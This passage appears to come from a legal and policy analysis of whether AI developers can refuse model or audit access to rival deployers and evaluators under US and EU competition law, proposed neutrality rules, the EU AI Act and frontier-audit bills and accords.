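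European law also starts from freedom of contract, but it puts more duties on dominant companies. A 2025 judgment about Google's software for cars increased those duties for companies that build a platform for others to use. A public model API may be such a platform.

### The American exceptions

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids monopolisation. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that Otter Tail, a power company in Minnesota and the Dakotas, had violated it by using its control of power lines to keep out competition. Some towns wanted to take over the supply of electricity to their residents. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other producers' power to them over its lines, although it did so for other customers.

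Ten years later, a federal appeals court considered AT&T's refusal to connect a competitor, MCI, to its local telephone networks. The court treated the networks as an essential facility, an input that rivals cannot do without or reproduce. *MCI v. AT&T* (1983) requires a plaintiff to prove four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
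3. The monopolist denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

A deployer would struggle to prove the second element as long as several developers sell comparable models. A developer whose servers are at capacity could also dispute the fourth.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is more useful to a deployer that has lost its supply. As Slawson recounts, one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and its smaller competitor, Highlands, owned the fourth. The two sold a joint pass for years, until the larger company ended the arrangement. It also stopped Highlands from buying its lift tickets and turned away Highlands customers who carried vouchers worth their full value in cash. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the jury could conclude that the larger company had given up short-term benefits to weaken its competitor.

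The Court has been much more cautious since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and a customer of one of its competitors sued because Verizon had been slow to fill the competitor's orders. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage investment, require judges to set prices and terms as regulators do, and make it easier for competitors to collude. It placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability, partly because Verizon, unlike the ski company, had never voluntarily sold the service in dispute. The Court added that it had never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine is unnecessary where a regulator can already order access.

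### A test built on lost profits

Slawson takes the current test from *FTC v. Facebook*, a 2021 trial court decision. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. Its decision to stop dealing with the rival must suggest that it was willing to lose money in the short term to harm competition, with no valid business purpose. The judge read this last condition strictly, requiring that harming competition be the only conceivable reason for the lost profit.

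A developer that cuts off one paying deployer while selling to everyone else easily meets the first two conditions. Windsurf and Cursor were both established customers, and their suppliers kept selling the same models to other coding tools. The lost-profit condition is much harder to prove.

Slawson illustrates the difficulty with a dominant cloud company that stops supplying chips to competing AI developers. If the company had spare chips it could have sold profitably, the plaintiff has an easy case. If it moves the chips to its own AI division and its model improves a lot, the company should win. If its model barely improves, the company can still argue that improvement was a conceivable aim, and under *Facebook* that may be enough. A model developer that moved capacity from a rival's coding tool to its own could use the same defence.

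The condition also misses some refusals that economists would call foreclosure. If enough of the rival's customers switch to the developer's own product, the developer's profit rises at once, so it has sacrificed nothing, even if the rival never recovers. If too few switch, the developer loses money, which could count as a sacrifice. American law is therefore better at catching a monopolist that loses money now to protect itself later than one that profits from its refusal immediately. Almost any refusal is immediately profitable when the developer's servers are full and other buyers are waiting.

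*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) supports this reading. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft withdrew some interfaces it had shared with other software companies, including the maker of WordPerfect, a competitor to Microsoft Word. A federal appeals court considered Microsoft's total profits, including those from its own office software, and found no evidence that it had given up short-term profit by withdrawing the interfaces.

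### New York v. Meta

The closest American precedent on access to an API is *New York v. Meta*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in April 2023. From 2007 Facebook let outside developers connect their apps to its social network, and its free APIs let people find their Facebook friends inside other apps. It later barred developers from using these connections to duplicate its core functions or promote competing networks. In 2013 it cut off Vine, Twitter's new video app. Facebook dropped the restrictions in December 2018, and two years later 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued.

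The trial judge dismissed the case in 2021. He ruled that a company may adopt a general policy of refusing competitors access, and that the individual cut-offs had happened too long before the suit. The same judge used similar reasoning in *FTC v. Facebook*. According to Slawson, he did not examine in that case whether the old cut-offs had been legal when they happened.

On appeal, the states argued that the policy worked like an exclusive contract because it discouraged developers from building anything that competed with Facebook. The appeals court disagreed because developers had remained free to build competing products and work with other networks. Facebook had only stopped them from using its platform to copy its core products.

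A ban on distillation closely resembles Facebook's policy, so it would probably survive in an American court. A developer that refused a coding tool access to its model simply because it sells a competing one could also rely on the precedent. But a deployer would be in a stronger position than the states were, because it could sue at once and could show that it had been a paying customer. Facebook gave up no fees when it closed a free API.

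### From Bronner to Android Auto

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. The traditional standard for refusals comes from the European Court of Justice's *Bronner* (1998). Mediaprint, a large Austrian newspaper group, ran a national home-delivery network, and Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a smaller daily, wanted to pay to use it. The Court would require Mediaprint to share only if three conditions held:

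- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the market for daily newspapers.
- Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing.
- Access was indispensable, because there was no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. Nor could Bronner rely on being too small to afford its own delivery network. It would have had to show that a second network would not be economically viable even for newspapers with Mediaprint's circulation. By the same reasoning, a small deployer could not rely on lacking the money to train a frontier model. It would have to show that even a company as large as the developer could not train one, and several companies have done so.

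The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), usually known as *Android Auto*, removed the indispensability condition for some platforms. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

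Google argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) notes that drivers were using JuicePass more, and that competing apps were also growing without Android Auto. The Court held that a refusal can still be abusive if the dominant company built its platform intending to let others use it, and if access makes the other company's app more attractive to consumers. A plaintiff must show that the refusal hindered competition, but need not show that anyone left the market. An Italian appeal court later upheld the decision against Google (Conventus Law, *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*).

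Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains why the Court treated Google differently from Mediaprint. Mediaprint had built its network for its own use, and a duty to share such a network would interfere with the owner's property and freedom of contract and reduce its incentive to invest. Those objections are weaker when the owner always meant outsiders to use its platform, as Google did with Android Auto.

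Google had published templates for certain kinds of app, but had none for JuicePass. The Court held that Google could refuse to make one if this would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to develop a template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price. A dominant platform may therefore have to build something new for a competitor.

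### Is a model API a platform?

A public model API fits much of the Court's description. Developers document it, advertise it to businesses and charge for it, and a coding tool is more attractive if it offers Claude or GPT models. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a dominant company that opens an asset to outsiders and later hinders particular ones is probably acting illegally. Windsurf's case was similar, except that Anthropic may not have been dominant.

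A developer could reply that an API is just a way of selling a model. Android Auto connects an app to a driver, whereas a model is an input to the deployer's product. Every request also uses computing power that the developer could sell to someone else, while one more app on a car's screen costs Google little once the template exists.

The capacity argument is a good reason to let a developer charge, and sometimes to let it limit supply. It is a weaker reason to apply *Bronner*, because the Court's distinction depends on whom the owner built the asset for, and a developer that has sold access to thousands of businesses can hardly claim that it built the API for itself.

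If a developer has kept a model for its own use and never offered it to outsiders, however, *Bronner* should apply, and a rival would have to prove that it cannot compete without access. The law may therefore give a developer a reason not to open its best model to outsiders. A model released to a few partners but not opened for the public to build on, as Mythos was at first, falls somewhere in between.

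European law is also tougher than American law on a supplier that keeps selling on bad terms. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, notes that after the *Slovak Telekom* judgment the Commission need not prove indispensability in such cases, only that the terms harm competition. A developer that slowed a rival's requests would be more exposed to this rule than one that had never dealt with the rival.

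A developer's prices can also shut out rivals. Suppose a developer sells its coding tool for $20 a month, but a typical user's requests would cost a rival $30 at API prices. A rival that matched the $20 price would lose $10 on each user, even if it had no other costs. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and under the EU's *TeliaSonera* judgment it can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable. The US Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a supplier with no duty to deal does not have to leave its rivals a profitable margin.

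### Meta and the AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission has already ordered Meta to restore access to an API in an AI market, but the AI companies in that case wanted access to a messaging service, WhatsApp, not to a model. Meta owns WhatsApp and offers its own assistant, Meta AI. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the API, and AI companies had used it to let people talk to assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban all general-purpose assistants except its own from 15 January 2026.

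According to GDN Online, the complaints came from the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor. The Commission opened an investigation in December. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission warned Meta on 9 February that it might intervene early, Meta let the assistants back in for a fee on 4 March, and the Commission replied in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta then offered a free month in May.

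On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore its old terms for WhatsApp, including free access, within five working days. The Commission's preliminary findings, set out in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), were that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and to have refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The Commission also found an urgent risk of serious harm, because new companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

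The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three of Meta's arguments that the Commission rejected: that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

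Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that represents it. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the case to test a power the Commission rarely uses. Meta has publicly objected that OpenAI and other very large companies will get free use of a product for which many European companies pay (quoted in ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta might also win on urgency. In 2001 a European court suspended interim measures against IMS Health, a health data company, within a few months, and the Commission later withdrew them (Steptoe, *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*).

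Lawyers disagree about what the Commission must prove in the main case. Steptoe expects the case to depend on whether access is indispensable, although the firm also thinks withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it in the first place. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that *Android Auto* already prohibits what Meta did, because Meta clearly built the API for other companies to use. The Commission's wording suggests that it agrees with the second view.

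A deployer that loses access to a model could use much of the Commission's reasoning. Like Meta, the developer would have withdrawn an interface it built for outsiders, and offering access at a prohibitive price would not be a defence. But WhatsApp is harder to replace, because its users cannot easily leave without their contacts, whereas a coding tool can often offer its users another model. A shortage of chips might also be a better defence than the technical pressures Meta cited, if the developer could prove it.

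The Commission can rarely act as fast as a developer. Its order came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban and nearly five months after it took effect. Windsurf and Cursor both regained full access in less time. An order to restore the previous terms might not have helped Cursor, because its complaint would have concerned a new model that OpenAI had never supplied to it.

### How strict should the duty be?

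Zapata Sevilla, writing in 2024, before *Android Auto*, wants courts to order access to general-purpose models only in extreme cases. He relies on the legal scholar Nicolas Petit's theory that large technology companies hold monopolies in their original markets but compete fiercely for new ones. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google in search, and Google responded with its own models. Companies take the risk of developing models partly because they expect to profit from products built on them. If they had to share every successful model with competitors, they might invest less in the next one.

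He accepts that indispensability may be too strict a condition for digital markets, and would focus instead on the refusing company's justification. A court would look for objective signs of an intent to exclude, such as the lost short-term profits in *Aspen Skiing*. It would find an abuse only if excluding competition was the sole plausible explanation for the refusal.

Inge Graef, whom Zapata Sevilla cites as an opponent, would set a lower bar where switching costs and network effects protect a company's position. Challengers are then unlikely to replace the dominant product, so the law should at least protect competition among companies that depend on it. Philipp Hacker, Johann Cordes and Janina Rochon favour new legislation on access and fairness. Slawson also wants broader duties, though mainly for companies that control chips, cloud computing and operating systems.

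The disagreement depends largely on whether the market for models has settled. The leading developer still changes, which supports Zapata Sevilla's caution about forced sharing. But a deployer can lose customers if even one important supplier refuses it access at a critical time. His proposed test would rarely help such a deployer, because developers can nearly always point to scarce capacity, distillation or security as another plausible reason for refusing. A less extreme rule could require the developer to show that its stated reason is true and that a milder measure would not have been enough.

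Zapata Sevilla also warns against laws that require access, because they make antitrust claims easier in the EU. Under *Slovak Telekom*, a company that already has a legal duty to share cannot rely on *Bronner*. In the United States, however, a regulator's power to order access is a reason for antitrust courts not to intervene under *Trinko*. An access law could therefore strengthen a deployer's antitrust case in the EU but weaken it in the United States.

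### The four refusals in both systems

Any claim against a single developer under these rules depends first on whether the developer has market power. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs. European courts presume dominance at a market share of 50% unless the circumstances are exceptional, and the Commission has long considered dominance unlikely below 40%. American courts usually require a higher share. In the 1945 *Alcoa* case, Judge Learned Hand considered 90% enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% doubtful, and 33% certainly too little.

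On these figures, Anthropic might be dominant in the EU today, while OpenAI, at 31%, probably would not be. But Menlo surveyed American buyers, so a European court would need other evidence. A court might also define a narrower market, such as models for programming, if customers would not accept other models as substitutes.

Both systems test for lasting market power. A developer gains most from delaying a rival when it has taken the lead after a major release, but that lead will probably end before anyone can call the developer dominant. The Supreme Court held in *Trinko* that plaintiffs who complain that a company used power in one market to gain an advantage in another must also show a dangerous probability that it will monopolise the second market.

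| | Model refused to a rival deployer | Audit access refused to a rival deployer | Access refused to an independent evaluator | Evaluators' time reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there dominance? | Possibly in the EU, doubtful in the US | The same | Only if one closed model counts as a market | Doubtful; the developer needs power as a buyer of evaluations |
| Is the input indispensable? | Rarely, while others sell similar models | For a deep audit of that model, yes | For a deep test of that model, yes | Only if too few qualified evaluators remain |
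| Is a rival harmed? | Yes, if it loses customers | Yes, if its customers require an audit | No | Yes, if it cannot get an audit |
| Possible justification | Capacity, distillation | Trade secrets, security | Trade secrets, security, staff time | Leaks between clients |
| US claim | Weak | Very weak | Almost none | Possible, as exclusive dealing |
| EU claim | Arguable | Arguable but novel | Weak | Possible |

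The two systems could differ most when a developer refuses a rival deployer audit access. An American court would probably ask whether the developer sells the same access to other customers. Few developers sell access to a model's internals, so the deployer would be asking for a new service, and *Trinko* discourages courts from ordering firms to provide one.

In the EU, the deployer could argue that an audit interface is like the template that Google had to consider making for JuicePass. An audit would make the deployer's product more attractive to hospitals and banks, and the developer could charge for building the interface. The developer might answer that access to internal signals would compromise the model's security. That answer would be strong against a request for the weights, but much weaker if the deployer asked only for the scores of a detector that runs on the developer's servers.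 The deployer's argument would stretch *Android Auto* well beyond its facts, since JuicePass needed a connection to Google's software, not information about it.

Lawyers would treat a developer's contracts reserving evaluators' time as exclusive dealing, because the developer is not refusing to supply anything. Slawson describes the same strategy for chips, in which a powerful buyer demands that suppliers sell to nobody else. American courts examine how much of the market such contracts close off, and seldom object when the share is below about 30% or 40%. In the earlier example, three large developers each bound a quarter of the evaluation firms, for a combined 75%. European courts have considered the combined effect of many similar contracts since *Delimitis* (1991), a case about exclusive beer supply to pubs, which could make a challenge there easier.

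### Why an evaluator fits badly

An evaluator can easily meet the indispensability condition that most deployers fail, because no other model can substitute for the one it wants to test. If a court accepted that access to that one model was a market, the developer would control the whole market.

A competition claim by a safety evaluator such as METR is difficult because refusing it access leaves competition unchanged. *MCI* requires the monopolist to have denied the facility to a competitor, and private plaintiffs in the United States must show an injury that results from reduced competition. METR could show neither, since it sells no competing product. *Bronner* requires a threat to competition in another market, and even *Android Auto* requires the refusal to hinder competition there.

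A commercial evaluator could try to define that other market as the sale of evaluations. European law protects a dominant company's customers as well as its competitors, so the evaluator might complain if a developer admitted Accenture but rejected an equally qualified firm. It would still have to prove that the choice distorted competition between evaluators, and explain why the developer would want that, since a company that buys evaluations normally gains from having more firms to choose from. The developer might prefer the firm it expects to write a gentler report, but competition law has no settled way to deal with that harm. A government institute or a charity that tests models free of charge would have an even weaker case, because it doesn't sell evaluations.

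Deployers could bring a more conventional claim if a developer's refusal to give evaluators access affected them. Suppose a developer let evaluators test its model inside its own coding product but not inside a rival's. The rival would lose customers who wanted an independent audit, and a court could treat the case as a refusal to give a competitor audit access.

### Refusals by several developers together

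Developers lose most of their freedom to refuse access if they agree to refuse together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union cover agreements between companies, and a plaintiff does not have to prove that any of the companies is dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could probably each refuse access to a small coding-tool company independently without breaking American law. If they agreed to refuse, the company would have almost nowhere else to buy access to a frontier model, and a court might condemn the agreement without studying its effects in detail.

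The difference matters for safety because developers increasingly discuss common standards, and might agree, for example, to supply only deployers that had passed a particular audit. *Radiant Burners* (1961) shows the legal risk. A manufacturer of gas heaters complained that a trade association had denied its product a seal of approval, using tests that were not objective and that competitors influenced. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the heaters. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. A shared audit requirement would be easier to defend if the tests were objective, open to every deployer and run by people who did not work for the deployer's competitors.

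Evaluators would also have a stronger claim against developers that refused access jointly than against one that refused alone. Developers compete with one another to obtain credible evaluations. If several agreed to refuse any evaluator that would not give them control over publication, they would be limiting that competition, and an evaluator refused by one could not get better terms from another. Similar terms alone would not prove such an agreement, since each developer may have decided separately that it wanted control.

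A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 alleges a different kind of coordination between developers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value customers get from their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The suit does not involve a refusal to supply any deployer or evaluator.

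The plaintiffs rely largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs will need to show that this was a commitment between competitors rather than four people expressing a similar opinion. Evidence that the companies delayed models because of it would help them.

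If an agreement is proved, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The justices would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Amodei anticipated the legal risk in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work.

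## Rules that would guarantee access

Competition authorities step in after a refusal, and usually have to prove that the company has market power. Under an access rule, a developer would know in advance whom it must supply and what it must let outsiders inspect. No law written for AI yet requires a developer to sell its model to a rival deployer. Some laws and bills would require developers to share information or give evaluators access, but the most demanding are either still bills or not yet in effect.

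### A neutrality rule for deployers

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to pass a neutrality rule that would require developers to treat similar customers alike, including their own products. The main clause of their sample statute follows one that Congress wrote for telephone companies in 1934. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model that each customer can get. The ban on discrimination in model versions would have mattered most in the recent cases, in which Anthropic withheld Claude 4 from Windsurf on launch day and OpenAI kept Astra from Cursor for about three months.

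The rule would not require the developer to be dominant, so it would cover even a start-up with ten customers. A finished law would need a size threshold, because the sample text defines a foundation model so broadly that an ordinary spam filter might count.

One clause would bar a developer from allocating scarce computing power in a way that favours its own products, its partners or companies it has invested in. Suppose its coding tool needs 60 units of capacity, a rival's tool needs 40, and only 80 are available. Today the developer can give its own tool all 60 and leave the rival with 20. If it had to cut both by the same proportion, its own tool would get 48 and the rival's 32.

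Other clauses would ban fees for switching to another model or using several at once, and stop a developer from using a customer's non-public business information to compete with that customer. A deployer would have a legal remedy if it could prove that a developer had misused its request logs in this way.

The clause on bundles needs rewriting. It bans selling access to a model together with a product that isn't needed to supply the model. Read literally, this could outlaw a subscription to Claude Code. The clause's supporters probably don't want that, since Ramzanali and Wheeler write that developers building applications is not in itself the problem.

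Developers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. A customer could then compare the speed it gets with the published policy, which would make throttling easier to detect. Publishing discounts has a drawback in a market with three main suppliers. Each could see immediately when another cut its prices, so a supplier would gain less from cutting its own.

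The paper doesn't settle who would enforce the rule, but it suggests the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a future digital regulator, possibly with lawsuits by states and private parties. The Federal Trade Commission could also try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect this would lead to litigation.

They conclude that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. This is probably right, because Anthropic was supplying three similar coding tools at the time and cited Windsurf's expected owner as a reason. The Cursor case would have been harder, because the sample statute does not define "similarly situated". OpenAI could have argued that a tool whose owner had distilled OpenAI's models was no longer similarly situated to other coding tools. The statute lets a developer protect itself against "malicious,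 deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but it does not mention distillation, and OpenAI acted because it feared a future breach of contract.

Requiring developers to charge equal prices would not prevent a margin squeeze like the earlier one, in which a rival pays $30 for the model behind a $20 coding tool. The developer could charge its own tool the same $30. The tool would record a loss of $10 per user, but if the model costs $12 to run, the company as a whole would earn $8 per user.

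A regulator could require the developer to price its own tool high enough to cover what a rival pays for the model. The sample statute has no such test, although its general ban on "undue" preferences might be enough. The developer could comply by lowering its API price or charging more for its own tool, so users might gain or lose.

### Would neutrality cover audits?

Ramzanali and Rajan's rule would cover some of what a deployer needs for an audit, though they do not mention audits or evaluators. It would let a rival demand the same fixed versions, usage limits and early testing that other customers get. If no customer gets reasoning traces, internal test reports or permission to attack the model, a rival could not demand them either, because a developer that refuses everyone is not discriminating.

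The sample statute counts businesses the developer owns as its customers, so Cursor might argue that OpenAI's Codex team is a customer and that Cursor should get the same documents that team gets. OpenAI could answer that colleagues who share a test report are not buying anything from each other. A legislature that wanted to guarantee audit access would do better to list that access in the statute than to rely on this argument.

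### What the EU AI Act gives deployers

In the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system in their work. A company that builds a product on a model is a "downstream provider", and the Act gives it a right to information.

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give such companies documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, its licence, the permitted uses, the formats and length of text it accepts, and some information about its training data.

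The annex does not list safety test results. A separate annex requires developers of the most capable models to document those results, but for regulators rather than deployers. A deployer could argue that the results are necessary for a "good understanding" of a model's limitations, and the developer could reply that the article also protects trade secrets. The Act's Code of Practice helps a little, because developers that have signed its transparency chapter promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

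Since 2 August 2026, a deployer that doesn't get its documents has been able to complain to the European Commission's AI Office under Article 89(2), and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so it doesn't help a deployer whose supplier has simply stopped selling. The Act also sets no deadline for deciding complaints.

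Article 25(4) comes closest to a right of audit access. When a company builds a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, it and its suppliers, including any model developer, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The developer must offer some help, but the parties negotiate the details, and a small deployer may have to accept the developer's terms.

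The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that proposal, a bank could not rely on Article 25(4) until December 2027. The maker of a coding tool would normally have no claim, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

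Neither article requires a developer to sell its model to anyone. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

### Who must admit evaluators

The strongest of these access rights now in force belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies or if the model may pose a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute had no comparable power when it lost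 early access to American models.

Other evaluators depend mainly on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta did not. Appendix 3.4 commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access, time and computing power. Examples of this access include activations, output probabilities, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. A developer can go without the outside evaluators if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

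The code also requires developers to give enough evaluators free access to test a model after its release, publish the criteria for choosing them, and get permission before training on their test conversations. A developer may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. These rules limit a developer's veto more clearly than Anthropic's and OpenAI's public promises do, although the developer still chooses the evaluators.

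The most detailed U.S. text is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September.

For one of the bill's two kinds of audit, large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. This requirement would cover companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The auditor would check only whether the company follows its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

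A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough and whether the company's safeguards work, including for models that only its own staff use.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, made voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire its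 auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The table compares these arrangements. For the accord, it relies on the commitments as Mascellino and Stan describe them.

| | Who picks the auditor | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | "Adequate" access, which can include model internals | After release, the evaluator, subject to a short delay | Only companies that sign |
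| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | The developer, which may redact | Not yet law |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licensed firms | The same, with narrower limits | The developer, but officials can review its redactions | Not yet law |
| White House Accord | The developer | None stated | Not stated | No |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord states its steps may later become law. The accord may still have an effect, since a company that misses a public deadline would have to explain why.

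Illinois already has a binding law, SB 315, that will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. Of the frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which was written shortly before the governor signed SB 315.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. That would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, but it would also remove the government's main check on which evaluators a developer can hire.

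### What the federal bill would change

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the licensed verifier would send its report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A developer could no longer keep a bad finding from the government or let evaluators in only on the condition that it can block their reports. The public would still see a redacted version, but the developer would have to explain each redaction, and the department would have 30 days to review any that officials thought too broad.

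The rules for the yearly audit are weaker and contradict each other. One provision gives officials only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

Developers would also have to respond to a verifier's findings. A developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether they were adequate. The developer would then have to report the findings and the verifier's opinion to the department within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to 86% of the significant findings it studied, so requiring a response could be the bill's most useful change. The developer would not automatically have to make every recommended repair. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary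 of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model.

Deployers would benefit less from the bill. It requires developers to publish their risk assessment results when they release a model, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gets a drug dose wrong would learn little from these reports, and the bill gives deployers no right to run their own tests.

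### Keeping auditors independent

All the arrangements in the table let the developer choose and usually pay its auditor, so they need some protection against developers shopping for a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms that every developer would have to accept, disclosure of all financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Under its proposals, the developer could correct factual errors in a report but not influence the conclusions. The paper also recommends experiments with other ways of paying auditors, since a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please that client.

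They would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The federal bill's licences would do part of this job. Applicants would have to show they are independent of the AI industry, and neither the yearly auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other. A licensed verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

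The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. This should encourage firms to enter a risky business, but it would also take away one reason to be careful. The threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful instead, and a department with very few licensed firms might hesitate to revoke a licence.

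Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They suggest the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically out of reach for now. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or study how to evaluate them, so they know the difficulties but may also benefit from a rule that requires audits.

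None of these texts clearly bans exclusive contracts with evaluators. The accord could make the shortage worse in the short run, because six companies have to hire auditors by the same day. Under the federal bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough licensed verifiers. The duty to hire a verifier would start for every very large developer one year after the department first licenses a firm with room for a client, even if that firm could serve only one of them.

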